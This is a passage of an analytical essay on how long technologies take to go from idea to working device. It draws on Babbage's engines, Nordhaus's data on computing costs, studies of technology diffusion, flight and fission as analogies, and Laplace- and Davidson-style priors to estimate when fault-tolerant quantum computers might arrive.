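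Changing the finishing event alters the wait, measured from 1837, by at most 30 years, or less than a third. Moving the starting event from 1837 to 1937 shortens the wait for the Z3 from 104 years to 4, a factor of about 25. A forecaster using this history therefore mainly has to decide how far along the target technology is now. Quantum computing in 2010 fits neither starting year well. It had laboratories, budgets and graduate students, so it was more like computing in 1937 than in 1837. But Aiken and Zuse were working with parts that the telephone and office-machine industries already relied on, whereas in 2010 nobody could buy a reliable qubit, the quantum counterpart of a binary digit.

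The figure of 4 to 8 years is also too favourable, because it covers only projects that succeeded. Bush's group at MIT began work on an electronic computer soon after 1936 and stopped in 1942 without completing one. Atanasoff's machine, which was designed only to solve systems of equations, never worked reliably, and he abandoned it in 1942. EDVAC, the intended successor to ENIAC, was designed by 1945 but not finished until 1952.

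### When computing became cheap

The cost of doing a fixed amount of arithmetic is the best evidence of when progress sped up, which the dates of first machines don't show. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006. He assigns a computing power of one to a clerk who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in eighty. The table gives the median cost in each period, in 2006 dollars, of an amount of calculation that would take that clerk about 278 hours.

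| Period | Computing power (clerk = 1) | Cost of 278 clerk-hours of calculation |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | $0.76 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | $0.034 |
| 1970s | 75 million | $0.0006 |

(For the 1950s Nordhaus's own table prints $76.40, which must be a misprint, since the growth rates he calculates from it imply about 76 cents.)

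Machines made calculation about five times cheaper in the hundred years after Babbage, and the cost fell more than a hundredfold in the next ten to twenty years. When Nordhaus tested for the year the trend changed, 1944 fitted best, though neighbouring years fitted nearly as well. In his regression, the cost fell by 0.6 per cent a year before 1945, too little to distinguish from no fall. From 1945 to 1955 the cost halved about every eighteen months.

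The early data are poor. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the figures for only 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates of an early machine's speed can differ by a factor of three. His history is not always reliable either. He writes that a British attempt to build a Difference Engine in the 1990s failed, but the machine in the Science Museum works. Still, a threefold error would matter little beside changes of this size, and the break around 1944 is hard to attribute to bad data.

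Gray's Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), gives a second set of figures. Gray measured how many bits a system could process per dollar of its price. By that measure, performance doubled every seven years from 1890, then every 2.3 years, and every year from 1985. Growth in his slow period is much faster than in Nordhaus's, but the overall pattern is the same.

Gray gives two dates for the end of the slow period. In the caption to his graph, he labels the period "before transistors" and extends it to 1960. In the text, he ends it in 1945 and attributes the next period to both tubes and transistors. The caption would support Aaronson, because it would mean that progress waited for the transistor. Nordhaus's data support the text, since costs began to fall sharply around the time of Colossus and ENIAC, nearly a decade before the first transistor computer.

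The arrival of later components does not match the accelerations neatly either. The slowest postwar decade began in 1975, shortly after the first microprocessor, when costs took about three years to halve. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. The fastest decade came next, from 1985 to 1995. Coyle and Hampton (2023) report in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that costs have kept falling since his series ended, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

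### What the transistor added

Relays and tubes made computers possible, and tubes also began the long fall in costs. Aaronson's claim therefore depends on the word "scalable", and the case for it is good.

A computer breaks down more often as engineers add tubes to it. If a tube lasts 20,000 hours on average, a computer with 18,000 of them, the size of ENIAC, will lose about one an hour. A computer with a million would lose one every 72 seconds, and nobody could keep it running long enough to be useful. Better tubes would raise the limit without removing it. Someone also has to wire each tube to the others. Soon after the transistor's invention, experts forecast that a future machine as powerful as ENIAC might need only 1,500 tubes and weigh 3,000 pounds. They meant this as a bold prediction, and it probably was bold for a machine built from tubes.

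Transistors last much longer than vacuum tubes and use far less power. Most important, manufacturers can make them in bulk, already connected. Bell and Gray explain that miniature circuits made in batches cost very little once the factory exists, and that shrinking them also makes them faster. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every year from 1958 until about 1972, and about every eighteen months after that. This steady trend made forecasting much easier. In 1975 Bell correctly predicted that a shared computer then costing a million dollars would cost $8,000 in 1997, but he did not foresee that people would be buying 100 million personal computers a year.

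These advantages explain how computers became common. According to Nordhaus, computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1 per cent of the American capital stock (the total value of buildings and equipment) in 1945 to 2.3 per cent in 2000. So if "scalable" means that engineers can keep adding parts almost indefinitely, at a price ordinary buyers can pay, Aaronson is right that computers needed the transistor to become scalable.

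The decisive step was arguably the integrated circuit rather than the transistor, since a million separate transistors would still have needed several million soldered joints. That would move the end of the wait for a suitable component from 1947 to 1958 at the earliest. Computing was also growing quickly before transistors. The median machine of the 1950s was about 70 times as fast as the median machine of the 1940s, and most of that gain came from tubes. The transistor let the growth continue for decades after tubes would probably have stalled, but a forecaster in 1950 who was waiting for a breakthrough in components would have missed that the growth had already begun.

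### Demand, war and theory

If Torres could have built a computer by about 1920, something other than components was missing, and one candidate is demand for long, repeated calculations. Demand for simple arithmetic was high. Manufacturers made about 780,000 calculating machines between 1911 and 1920, compared with some 50 in the first half of the nineteenth century. Most buyers wanted to add up columns of figures, and a desk machine did that well. In 1909 Burroughs advertised that its machine let a clerk add six times as fast. A computer that follows a long program is worth its cost only to someone who often needs long calculations, and before the 1930s few people did.

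Even after the war, some experts doubted there would be many customers for computers. In 1946 Charles Darwin, the director of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, thought a single machine might be enough for the whole country. Alan Turing, who was then designing a computer at the laboratory, had estimated that it would cost £11,200. A commercial version of Turing's machine later sold well.

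The war supplied both demand and money for computers. The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed tables for aiming artillery, and the British government was running ten Colossus machines by 1945. However, Zuse, Aiken, Stibitz and Atanasoff had all begun before the war, and Aiken's main backer was IBM. The war also stopped some projects. Work on Bush's electronic computer, which was meant to multiply two six-digit numbers in about a fifth of a second, ended when its chief engineer left for the atomic bomb project. Flowers, who reviewed the MIT reports in 1979, had hardly any doubt that the project would otherwise have produced something like ENIAC. The war probably brought the large tube machines forward by a few years, but it did less for the relay machines.

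Theory is a weaker candidate, at least for the first machines. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation, given the right instructions in its memory. In his master's thesis at MIT the next year, Claude Shannon showed that circuits of switches obey the algebra of logic that George Boole had worked out in the mid-nineteenth century. An engineer could then write a circuit as a formula, simplify it, and build an equivalent circuit with fewer relays. Both results were important later, but Zuse had started before either, and Aiken's machine did not depend on them. Turing's work had a clearer effect on the next generation of machines. The mathematician Max Newman, who knew it well and had seen Colossus working, set up the Manchester laboratory that produced the Baby.

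Each new designer before the 1930s also had to start more or less from scratch. Babbage's work led to no second attempt in his lifetime, Ludgate died at 39, and Torres's designs had almost no effect outside Spain. Secrecy later had a similar effect in places, since few people knew about Colossus until the 1970s. But after 1945, groups in Britain and the United States read one another's reports and copied one another's designs. This exchange must account for some of the sudden acceleration, though neither Nordhaus nor Gray tries to measure how much.

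### Whether the builders knew about Babbage

To check the common claim that the computing pioneers of the 1930s and 1940s had never heard of Babbage, Metropolis and Worlton of Los Alamos searched the pioneers' publications and wrote to those still alive. They distinguished knowing about Babbage from being influenced by him, since only knowledge leaves clear traces in documents.

Zuse said that he first heard of the Analytical Engine in 1939, through a patent application in the United States, after he had settled the main ideas of his own machine. Stibitz did not know that he was taking up Babbage's work. Aiken did know, and gave Babbage about five paragraphs of his 1937 proposal, but he described the Analytical Engine as working by finite differences, the method of the Difference Engine. The Mark I as first built also lacked the branching in Babbage's design, which suggests that Aiken was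 encouraged by Babbage's example but took less from his engineering. Bush discussed Babbage in a 1936 lecture so casually that he seems to have expected the audience to recognise the name.

The builders of electronic machines also gave mixed answers. John Mauchly, who co-led the ENIAC project, did not recall knowing of Babbage's ideas at the time. Tom Kilburn, who helped build the Baby, did not either, although his colleague Frederic Williams did. Turing discussed Babbage in print in 1950 and probably knew about him earlier, because the wartime code-breakers talked about the Analytical Engine at meals. John von Neumann, who wrote the first report on EDVAC, never mentioned Babbage in his publications.

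Babbage was never really forgotten. Metropolis and Worlton list publications that refer to him between 1889 and 1948, with no gap longer than 17 years. The best case that he influenced later computers involves Bush. Randell traces the influence from Bush's project to Perry Crawford, an MIT student whose 1942 thesis drew on that project. Crawford later helped persuade the builders of Whirlwind, an important early American computer, to make it digital. The connection is real but weak, and Whirlwind came after ENIAC.

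Zuse and Stibitz matter most for the argument about timing because they developed relay computers without any help from Babbage, at about the same time as others who had read about him. Even if Babbage had never designed the Analytical Engine, somebody would very likely have built a general-purpose computer in the 1940s. The 104 years from his account of the engine to the Z3 therefore mostly reflect how early he was.

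## Measured waits across many technologies

Economists and marketing researchers have measured waits for dozens of technologies besides the computer. Their main averages range from about 8 years to about 45, far less than the 104 years between Babbage's account of his engine and the Z3. But most of these averages cover only the time after a working device exists, and the Z3 was the first working device of its kind, so they are a better guide to computing after 1941 than to the century before.

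### Three different waits

A new technology has to go from an idea to a working device, then to a first sale, and then to wide use. For the personal computer, Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, date the concept to the 1950s, technical feasibility to the 1960s and the first commercial machines to 1974. Sales stayed low until 1982, when they nearly quadrupled to more than 3 million. That was eight years after the first sale and about thirty years after the idea.

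A finished device can also take years to sell widely. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, cite the zip fastener, which had its modern form by 1913 but did not sell well until the 1930s. They list many possible reasons for such delays. The inventor may have no money for promotion, or a large firm may hold a product back to protect the one it already sells. Customers may be waiting for a lower price, or for something else the product needs, as mobile phones needed transmission towers.

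In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks blames many wrong predictions on people who confuse one time scale with another. He allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He says that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes another twenty years or more to spread once it is a well-engineered product. These figures are rules of thumb from experience, not measurements.

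Aaronson's comparison is about the first wait, from idea to device. The later waits in computing were fairly ordinary, since only 41 years passed between the Z3 and the jump in personal computer sales.

### What researchers have counted

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) covers thirteen technologies, including cars, cash machines and nuclear power. It measures the time from the first laboratory test until the number in use reached a fifth of its peak. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) covers a shorter period for sixteen technologies, from steam engines to electric bicycles. This "formative phase" begins when manufacturers start producing a technology repeatedly for sale and ends when 2.5 per cent of its potential users have it.

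Marketing researchers have concentrated on the period before sales grow. Kohli and colleagues measured the time from the last patent before launch to the first substantial sales for 32 American household products. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus (2002) studied 30 consumer and industrial products and separated the wait for a first sale from the wait for "take-off", the sudden jump in sales that followed.

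Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied how long technologies took to reach each country after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to recent technologies such as 4G phone networks and electric cars. Countries seldom recorded when a technology arrived, so Fink and colleagues worked out the date from the shape of its later growth. In simplified form, they assume that the logarithm of a technology's use in year *t* is *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T* − *D*), where *T* is the year of invention and *D* is the delay before the country adopted it. The last term climbs steeply just after adoption and then flattens, so if use is still climbing steeply when the records begin, the technology probably arrived shortly before.

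| Study | Cases | Counted from | Counted to | Average wait (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 household products | Last patent before launch | Substantial sales | 8 | 0–23 |
| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 products | Invention | First sale | 30 | not available |
| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 products | First sale | Take-off | 14 | 2–37 |
| Bento and Wilson | 16 energy technologies | Repeated commercial production | 2.5% of potential users | 22 | 4–85 |
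| Gross and colleagues | 13 technologies | Laboratory test | 20% of peak use | 32 (median) | 20–69 |
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Adoption in each country | 45 | not available |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention | Adoption in each country | 41 | 2–119 (technology averages) |

(The averages for Agarwal and Bayus are those that Bento and Wilson report. The range for take-off comes from dates that Bayus and colleagues list for thirty products, which also average 14 years.)

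Only steam and motor ships, at 119 years, and mechanical spindles for spinning, at 117, had average waits above a century. These averages cover many countries, some of which adopted the technologies very late. Advanced economies typically got new technologies 20 to 80 years before the world average. Because the averages depend on when a technology reached the poorest countries, they are a bad guide to when a machine will first work somewhere.

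The estimates of adoption delays are also rough. Fink and colleagues kept only 57 per cent of theirs after dropping those that were imprecise or implausible. They counted an estimate as implausible only if it put adoption more than ten years before the invention, so their averages still include some estimates that put adoption before the technology existed.

The longest wait in Gross and colleagues' sample, 69 years for the car, is largely a result of their definition. They count the wait as ending in 1954, when the United States first had a fifth of the 258 million household vehicles it had in 2014. But Americans had taken to cars decades earlier, and much of the later growth came from a larger and richer population. The 46-year wait for efficient "combined cycle" gas-fired power stations includes fifteen years in which European rules restricted the use of gas for generating electricity,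 so part of that wait, as with Babbage's engine, had nothing to do with engineering.

Similar technologies have somewhat similar waits. In the same sample, the median wait was 43 years for ways of generating electricity and 27 for consumer products and other technologies that use energy. Products that replaced something familiar, such as flat televisions, tended to spread faster than products that created a new market. Bento and Wilson also found shorter formative phases for technologies that could use existing infrastructure. These comparisons rest on very few cases, but they suggest that a forecaster should at least choose source cases that need about as much new infrastructure as the target.

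### Whether waits have shortened

Newer technologies spread faster in the cross-country data. Fink and colleagues estimate that the delay falls by about 1.1 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, or by two thirds over a century. The telegraph took 51 years to reach the average country, the personal computer 14 and 4G only 2. Energy technologies are an exception: solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37.

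Studies of single markets give weaker support to the idea that waits have shortened. Kohli and colleagues found practically no relation between a product's launch year and the length of its wait. Bento and Wilson saw no clear acceleration either, although the steam engine had by far the longest formative phase. But in the dates from Bayus and colleagues, products first sold before 1940 took 18 years on average to take off, and later ones took about 10.

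Some of this apparent speeding up arises because new technologies must spread quickly to be counted before a study's data end. The 4G data end in 2023, fourteen years after the first commercial network, so no country in them could have waited longer than fourteen years. A product that went on sale in 1983 and took 37 years to take off, as the electric blanket did, would have done so in 2020, too late for a study published in 2002.

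The cut-off can't explain the whole trend. Kidney transplants, which date from 1954, took 14 years to reach the average country in the sample, and slower countries had decades to appear in the data. Waits for adoption have probably shortened, but we can't infer from this that the wait from idea to device has shortened too.

### The wait for a first device

None of these datasets measures the wait from the original idea, partly because ideas are hard to date. Gross and colleagues count from the silicon solar cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, which gives 55 years to wide use of solar power in Germany. They note that scientists had established the underlying effect, the production of electricity from light, in the late 1870s. Counting from then would make the wait about 130 years. Long waits like Babbage's are rare for working devices but may be common for scientific principles and rough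 designs.

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, has tried to measure how long an invention takes to appear once everything it needs is available, which is closer to what Aaronson had in mind. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), he had Claude, an AI model, assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and most could not have. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes his figures for 166 inventions, of which about 64 per cent appeared within 50 years of the "earliest plausible" date and 90 per cent within 50 years of the "earliest straightforward" date.

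If that is right, most of a very long wait is spent waiting for other inventions. This supports Aaronson's general account, that technology has to catch up with theory, better than the history of the Analytical Engine does. But the dates are an AI model's judgements about events that never happened, and the actual dates of the inventions may have influenced them. The fifty-year margin is also generous, since an invention could be 49 years late, longer than most of the waits in the table, and still count as prompt.

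In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford argues that a delay needs explaining only if it is abnormally long, and that waits of decades were normal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. By that standard, the ten to twenty years between when Torres or Aiken could have built a computer and when somebody did are unremarkable.

### Flight and fission

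Aaronson's other precedent was heavier-than-air flight. In 1799 George Cayley, an English landowner, engraved a silver disc with a flying machine that had a fixed wing, a tail for steering and a separate means of propulsion. On the other side he drew the forces acting on the wing. Most earlier designers had copied birds and expected flapping wings to provide both lift and thrust. Cayley separated the two, as aeroplanes still do. He published his principles in 1809 and 1810 and built gliders, one of which is said to have carried an employee across a valley in 1853. But he had no suitable engine, because the steam engines of his day were far too heavy for the power they produced.

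Later experimenters worked on other parts of the problem. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, steering by shifting his weight. He died after a crash in 1896. That year the American astronomer Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile. In 1903 he twice tried to launch a full-size version with a pilot and a powerful petrol engine, and both times it fell into the Potomac.

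Wilbur and Orville Wright concentrated on control. They twisted the wings to keep the machine level. Their first gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from published figures, so they tested small wings of different shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. They added an engine, a fairly weak one of about 12 horsepower, only after they had a glider they could steer. On 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second failure, they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

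The wait from Cayley's disc to the Wrights was 104 years, exactly as long as the wait from Babbage's account of his engine to the Z3. The match is a coincidence that depends on the choice of dates, and it makes the two cases look more alike than they are. According to Marginal Revolution, powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s, when light enough engines appeared, so the Wrights were only about fifteen years late. Cayley, unlike Babbage, lacked a component that nobody could have made for him at any reasonable price. But Langley had a much stronger engine than the Wrights and still failed, so the engine was not enough, and people also had to learn how to fly.

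Nuclear fission went from discovery to use in under seven years. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split, and Frisch confirmed it by experiment in January 1939. Physicists in several countries saw at once that a chain reaction might be possible and told their governments. A team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945.

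Fission was faster partly because the war gave the American government a reason to spend some two billion dollars on it. The physics also helped, since scientists could estimate roughly how much energy to expect from a few measurements. A forecaster who started counting when fission was discovered would have had little warning of the bomb, less than seven years, although the physicist Leo Szilard had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew which element would work.

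Fission took 7 years to produce a weapon for a government at war and about 40 to become a major source of French electricity. Gross and colleagues date nuclear electricity from 1941, its first commercial supply in France from 1959 and its wide use there from 1980. Someone who uses fission as a source case has to say which of these two histories the target resembles.

### Choosing the past that fits

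A forecaster can justify almost any date by choosing flight, fission or the Analytical Engine as the analogy. They can cite the Wright brothers to argue that experts underestimate technology, or cite flying cars to argue the opposite, because inventors have been building them since the 1920s without finding many buyers. Critics of historical forecasting object that anyone can find the pattern they want by choosing the technology, the period and the measure.

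The datasets bear this out, at least for the measure. Several of them include the car and the mobile phone, with very different results.

| What the researchers counted | Car (years) | Mobile phone (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First sale to take-off (Bayus and colleagues) | 19 | 3 |
| Last patent to substantial sales (Kohli and colleagues) | not included | 13 |
| Repeated production to 2.5% of potential users (Bento and Wilson) | 23 | 14 |
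| Invention to adoption in the average country (Fink and colleagues) | 39 | 14 |
| Laboratory test to 20% of peak use (Gross and colleagues) | 69 | 29 |
| Earliest possible start to latest possible finish (Bento and Wilson) | 82 | 55 |

The last row comes from Bento and Wilson's check on their own choice of dates. They compared several reasonable definitions of the start and end of the formative phase and took the longest interval these allowed. This raised the average over their sixteen technologies from 22 years to 75. For wind power, the wait grew from 15 years to 115, because people had generated electricity from wind in the 1890s but Danish manufacturers did not begin steady production until the 1970s.

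Some technologies have no clear date when they became practical. Doctors tried glass contact lenses in 1888, plastic ones followed in the 1930s and soft ones a few decades later, and each kind was easier to wear than the last. Speech recognition also improved slowly, from recognizing spoken digits in 1952 to recognizing about a thousand words in 1976, but to most people it seemed to arrive suddenly in the 2010s, when it became accurate enough to be useful.

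The freedom to choose is a serious problem, but some choices suit a question better than others. An investor who wants to know when a product will sell should look at take-off, and a government planning its electricity supply should look at wide use. Forecasters have much less room to pick a convenient answer if they define the starting event, the finishing event and the reference class before they look up any waits, which few people who cite Babbage or the Wrights have done.

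Some critics prefer to study the physics of a new technology instead of historical analogies. Their argument is good for predicting how much a technology will matter, but weaker for predicting when it will arrive. A forecaster in the early twentieth century could have used precise measurements of atomic masses to infer that nuclear weapons would be enormously powerful, which the history of conventional explosives could not have shown. But the forecaster could not have used those measurements to predict that Hahn and Strassmann would discover fission in 1938.

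### Counting the ideas that are still waiting

Even a carefully chosen reference class will mislead if it contains only successes. This error is called survivorship bias, and it affects most of the datasets above. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, mainly because they wanted good data and familiar examples. Kohli and colleagues did the same, adding that managers assume their products will succeed and want to know what happens if they do. All thirty innovations that Agarwal and Bayus studied led to successful markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*

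That may be the right sample for a manager, but a forecaster who does not know whether a technology will ever work also needs to count failures and unfinished cases. Gross and colleagues' sample has one unfinished case, LED lighting, which made up only 0.6 per cent of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. They list its wait as 24 years, noting that it has not reached wide use, so the true figure must be higher.

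Leaving out unrealised ideas can make the typical wait for a technology look too short. Suppose that, of ten ideas for new machines, six became working devices after 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 65 years, and four remain unrealised after 25, 50, 80 and 100 years. The six successes took an average of 30 years, with a median of 25, but three of the four unrealised ideas have already waited at least 50 years.

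The simplest correction is to include the unfinished waits at their present length. The ten waits then add up to 435 years, an average of 43.5 years. This average is still too low, because the four unfinished waits are getting longer.

A better method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each unrealised idea for as long as anyone has observed it. Each time an idea is realised, statisticians calculate the fraction of ideas still under observation that remain unrealised, then multiply these fractions together.

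| Years since the idea | Ideas under observation | Realised at this point | Estimated share still unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 15 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 65 | 3 | 1 | 31% |

The idea that has waited 25 years so far counts in the first three rows and then drops out, because nobody knows whether it will succeed by year 30. At 30 years, six ideas remain under observation and one succeeds, so the share still waiting falls to five sixths of 70 per cent, or 58 per cent. The share drops below half at 40 years, so the median wait is 40 years instead of 25. About 31 per cent of ideas take longer than 65 years, though none of the six successes did.

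The method cannot give an average wait without an assumption about the ideas still unrealised when the table ends. If every unrealised idea has the same chance of success each year, the best estimate of the average is the total time waited divided by the number of successes, which is 435 divided by 6, or 72.5 years. That is more than twice the historian's figure for the same ten ideas. Dividing 6 by 435 instead gives the yearly probability of success. If one of the four unrealised ideas is impossible, like a perpetual-motion machine, its wait will never end and no average exists.

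Real lists of ideas are harder to complete than this one. Historians remember Babbage and Cayley partly because computers and aeroplanes now exist, and they have less reason to look for equally ingenious designers of machines that never worked. A list made from their books will leave out many ideas that have not yet been realised, which makes waits look too short. But once a technology succeeds, historians also look for the earliest person who thought of it, and each earlier precursor they find makes the wait look longer. Nobody has measured which of these biases is larger.

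## From past cases to a probability

A forecaster who has collected waiting times from past cases must still turn them into a probability for the target case. The arithmetic is short, but choosing its inputs is hard.

### What one case can contribute

In an invented example, four source cases have waits of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years. It makes sense to compare waits by ratio, because going from 10 years to 20 is a much bigger change than going from 70 to 80. Statisticians do this with logarithms, and the easiest way here is to count doublings. The four waits are 0, 1, 2 and 3 doublings of 10 years. Their average is 1.5 doublings, or about 28 years, which is the central guess for a fifth case.

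The differences among the four cases show how far off that guess might be. They lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 doublings from the average, and the squares of these distances add up to 5. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of cases) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.29 doublings. An interval that should contain the fifth wait 80 per cent of the time extends 2.36 doublings either side of the average, a factor of about 5. This is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 + 1/4), because the average is itself uncertain, and by 1.64, from the standard statistical table for samples of four. The interval runs from about 5.5 years to 146, assuming that all five waits come from a single bell-shaped distribution on the logarithmic scale.

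A single case is its own average, so the formula for the standard deviation divides zero by zero and the calculation gives no interval. Two cases give an interval, but one too wide to be useful. For example, the waits for flight (104 years) and the atomic bomb (7 years) give an 80 per cent interval of about a week to 36,000 years.

A single case does support the weaker statement that the source and the target are equally likely to have the longer wait, provided both come from the same distribution, whatever its shape. Babbage described his engine 110 years before the transistor, so on this assumption quantum computers have an even chance of taking longer than 110 years. But people cite Babbage because the wait was so long, rather than picking him at random, so the chance that another technology will take even longer is probably well below a half.

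The forecaster could also take the spread from other cases. If the spread of the four invented cases were known to be exactly right, Babbage's 110 years would give an interval from about 22 to 560 years. The width of that interval comes entirely from the four cases, and a forecaster who has them might as well use their average too.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it

None of this uses the history of the technology being forecast. For example, physicists have been trying to build quantum computers for decades, and their failure so far is some evidence that building one is hard.

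The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem: how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know about it is that it has risen on each of *s* days. He assumed that the sun had the same unknown chance of rising each day and that, beforehand, every value of that chance was equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

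In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. After 64 years without success, the rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this too high, because the same rule would have given the field's founders a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 per cent.

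His solution was to replace Laplace's 50 per cent with a lower starting chance, 1/*N*. This amounts to starting with *N* imaginary years, one of them a success. After *n* real years of failure, there is still one success, now out of *N* + *n* years, so the chance of success next year is 1/(*N* + *n*) and the chance of another failure is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). If next year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1). To get the chance of failing for *m* more years, multiply *m* of these fractions together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving

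(*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

At the very start, when *n* is zero, this falls to one half after *N* − 1 years. So *N* − 1 is the median wait that the forecaster expected before anyone began. If *M* stands for that median, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*M* + *n* + *m*),

or the years ahead divided by the sum of the expected median, the years already failed and the years ahead. Multiplying every term by twelve leaves the fraction unchanged, so it no longer matters whether the forecaster counts in years or months.

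Davidson calls the result a "semi-informative prior". A prior is a probability someone holds before considering the detailed evidence. Laplace's prior assumes no knowledge, while Davidson's includes a rough idea of how long such projects usually take.

### Quantum computers by 2036

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could factor very large numbers quickly, which gave people a strong reason to want one. Suppose serious effort began then, and success means a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that corrects its own errors fast enough to run long calculations like Shor's. That makes 32 failed years by the end of 2026. The table shows what the rule gives for the next ten years.

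| Median wait expected in 1994 | *N* | Chance of success in 2027 | Chance of success by 2036 | Median date, as seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Laplace's rule) | 2 | 2.9% | 23% | 2059 |
| 10 years | 11 | 2.3% | 19% | 2068 |
| 49 years | 50 | 1.2% | 11% | 2107 |
| 110 years (Babbage to the transistor) | 111 | 0.7% | 7% | 2168 |

In 1994, an optimist who expected a wait of 10 years and a pessimist who expected 110 disagreed by a factor of 11. By 2026 their ten-year forecasts differ by a factor of less than three, because the failures have made the optimist revise much more. The optimist's estimate of the chance for the coming year has fallen from 1 in 11 to 1 in 43, while the pessimist's has fallen only from 1 in 111 to 1 in 143.

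Each year of failure also makes the median date two years later, one because the year has passed and one because the task now looks harder. For a Babbage-like wait, the median date was 2104 as of 1994 and is 2168 as of 2026. Adding 110 years to a starting date misses this shift, because the resulting date stays the same however long the failures continue.

The top row gives the popular rule of thumb that something which has lasted 32 years will probably last about another 32. Davidson warns against it. A month-old building will very likely stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

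The starting date matters less than the expected median. Counting from 1982, when physicists were already discussing quantum computers, lowers the 11 per cent figure only to 10. How fast the forecaster learns from failure matters more. Davidson allows for this with a further number, *v*, which makes the next year's chance 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). The table uses *v* = 1. At *v* = 1/2 each failure counts double, and the 11 per cent becomes 8. A forecaster who was certain from the start that the yearly chance was 1 in 50 would learn nothing from 32 failures and would still put the chance for the next decade at 18 per cent. Davidson prefers values between 1/2 and 1, mostly because the resulting changes in the forecast seem reasonable to him.

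The same method shows how strongly a delay should count as evidence that quantum computers are impossible. Suppose that in 1994 a sceptic gave impossibility a probability of 20 per cent, and expected a median wait of 49 years if quantum computers were possible. If they are impossible, failure in each of the 32 years since was certain. If they are possible, the chance of 32 years of failure was 49/81, or about 60 per cent. The sceptic should now put impossibility at 29 per cent, which lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 11 to 8 per cent. The 20 per cent would have risen only to 24 if the expected median had been 110 years, but to 51 if it had been ten. A long delay is therefore strong evidence against a technology only for people who expected it soon, and Aaronson told the journalist much the same thing.

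### Counting effort instead of years

The calculation so far gives 1995, when few people worked on quantum computers, the same weight as 2026. One of Aaronson's readers objected to this and proposed counting person-years instead.

If research effort has grown by 10 per cent a year from a very small beginning, the total effort to date also grows by about 10 per cent a year. In ten years the total will be 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, times as large, so the next decade will contain about 1.6 times as much effort as all the years so far. If we count the past effort as 32 units, an average of one per year, the next decade will supply 51. Replacing 10 with 51 in the rule gives 51/(49 + 32 + 51), which raises the chance of success by 2036 from 11 per cent to 39 per cent. The chance is 26 per cent with a median of 110 units and 55 per cent with a median of 10.

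This large increase depends on several assumptions. The growth rate is illustrative, and a rate of 20 per cent a year would raise the result from 39 to 67 per cent. Real rates are hard to measure. For AI, Davidson found estimates from 3 to 21 per cent a year in data on researchers, papers and conference attendance. The calculation also assumes that growth will continue, and that a thousand people working for one year are as likely to succeed as one person working for a thousand years.

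The 49 used to mean calendar years, and now it means units of effort, each equal to the effort of an average past year. This change assumes that the original guess did not allow for growth in effort. Someone who in 1994 expected a wait of 49 calendar years and foresaw the growth was expecting about 160 units, because the later years would contain much more effort. Putting 160 into the rule instead of 49 gives 21 per cent. About two thirds of the increase from 11 to 39 per cent therefore depends on whether the original guess already allowed for growth.

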